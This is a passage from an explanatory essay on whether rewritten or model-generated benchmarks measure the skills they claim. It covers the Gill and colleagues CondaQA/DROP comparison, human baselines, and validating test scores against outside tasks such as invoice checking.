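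Irrelevant information has distracted later models too. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to artificial word problems. On five-step problems, the share that Grok-3-Beta solved with every step correct fell from 43% with 1 irrelevant statement to 19% with 15. The drop was steeper on problems that needed more steps. Much stronger models have appeared since Grok-3-Beta's release in early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how leading models perform now.

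### When a rewritten test becomes easier

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared questions written by people with questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to the same guidelines. It used two reading tests: CondaQA, which is about the meaning of negation, and DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage. The researchers improved the model's instructions over many rounds before it wrote the new questions.

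In a final check, 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions met the guidelines. Sixteen language-technology researchers then judged a sample without knowing whether a person or the model had written each question. On CondaQA, they rated 65% of the model's questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. On DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%.

The model's questions were nevertheless easier. Gill and colleagues tested five models on valid questions with agreed answers. The CondaQA scores are accuracies, and the DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

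| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

GPT-4o moved from last place to first on CondaQA, and Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But with only about 60 model-written questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain much of the change in ranking. On DROP, the five models kept the same order while their scores rose by 17 to 24 points. These results again show that we can infer little from whether rankings change.

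The size of the DROP gap is also uncertain. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on this sample of human-written questions but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full test, close to its 84.8 on the model-written ones. The sample contained only questions for which someone had later written a more complicated version, and these may have been unusually hard. DROP's original writers also had to produce questions that BiDAF, an early reading model, couldn't answer, while GPT-4 Turbo didn't have to. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the human-written questions were selected.

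Even so, the study is a useful warning that reviewers who check only whether each question is valid, a common practice, won't notice that a test has become easier. Gill and colleagues think that the researchers preferred the model's questions partly because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely. On CondaQA, the model's questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

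### Comparing people on both versions

Benchmark makers often report how well people do on the new version, but they learn more by testing similar people on both versions with the same time and tools.

If people's scores fall along with the models' scores, the new questions don't just exploit a quirk of language models. But the added difficulty still may not come from the intended skill, because people would also do worse if the questions had wrong answer keys, used dense legal prose or required spelling words backwards. When AFLite filtered SNLI, people's accuracy fell by about 10 points and RoBERTa's by 30, and part of the human drop probably came from questions with disputable labels.

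If people's scores hold steady on the rewritten questions while the models' scores fall, widespread faults in those questions are unlikely. The models may lack a skill that people have mastered, which a good test should reveal. Or they may have trouble with something irrelevant to the skill being tested that people handle easily, such as identifying individual letters in a word.

Comparing how far human and model scores drop can also mislead, because a lower starting score makes a larger drop likely. CondaQA asks each question about four versions of a passage. People answer 91.9% of the original questions correctly and get all four versions right 81.6% of the time, a drop of about 10 points. For o3-mini, the figures are 72.4% and 45.9%, a drop of about 26 points. If errors on the four versions were independent, people would have dropped by about 21 points and the model by about 45.

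Comparing experts with beginners gives better evidence about the skill. Suppose accountants and twelve-year-olds take the original arithmetic benchmark and two harder versions.

| | Original | More steps | Backwards spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Twelve-year-olds | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Gap | 35 points | 55 points | 28 points |

These numbers are invented. Extra arithmetic should lower scores more for people who are worse at arithmetic, as it does in the middle column. Backwards spelling removes a fifth of everyone's correct answers, so the gap shrinks. Accountants and children differ in many other ways, including reading ability, so the test's makers would do better to compare people who are similar apart from their arithmetic.

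For very advanced questions, only experts can provide a meaningful baseline, and it may be most useful for estimating the highest achievable score. If specialists with plenty of time score only 80%, but agree with each other on most of the answers marked wrong, the answer key probably needs checking. People's scores also depend on effort and pay, so the benchmark's makers should report who took the test, how long they spent and what help they had.

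### Predicting performance elsewhere

The strongest evidence comes from tasks outside the benchmark. If the harder arithmetic test measures arithmetic better than the saturated one, its scores should better predict how well models do other work that needs arithmetic, such as checking a bakery's invoices. They should also predict that work better than scores from a test of general ability do.

The outside tasks also must not share the benchmark's peculiarities. A test that requires answers written backwards will predict performance very well on other tasks with the same requirement. Predicting how models do on real invoices is convincing because the invoices share little with the test apart from the arithmetic.

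This takes a lot of models. If 12 models' scores on the new test correlate at 0.6 with their results on the invoices, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. Adding models narrows the interval, but if the models differ greatly in general ability, the original problem with rankings returns.

Benchmark makers can also train a model on the new questions and see whether it gets better at the independent tasks. For a fair comparison, they should train a second copy on the same number of neutral rewrites. If the first copy improves on new benchmark questions but not on invoices, it has probably learned the format. If it doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because a sound test can be poor training material.

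Benchmark makers seldom run either test, since each can take more work than rewriting the benchmark. It is much easier to report that the ranking of models didn't change, or to treat the drop in scores as proof that the new version is valid, as RIDE's abstract does.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a limited version of the training test. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, using different templates from those in the test. It got slightly better at problems with one added clause and worse at problems with two. They suggest that more training data won't improve models' reasoning, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that. The model may have learned habits that suit problems of one length, such as stopping after a certain number of steps. Nezhurina and colleagues similarly trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems about Alice's family. It had answered almost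 none correctly before training, and afterward it did well across different versions of the problems. To find out whether either model had learned a more general skill, someone would have to test it on problems that the benchmark's makers didn't write.
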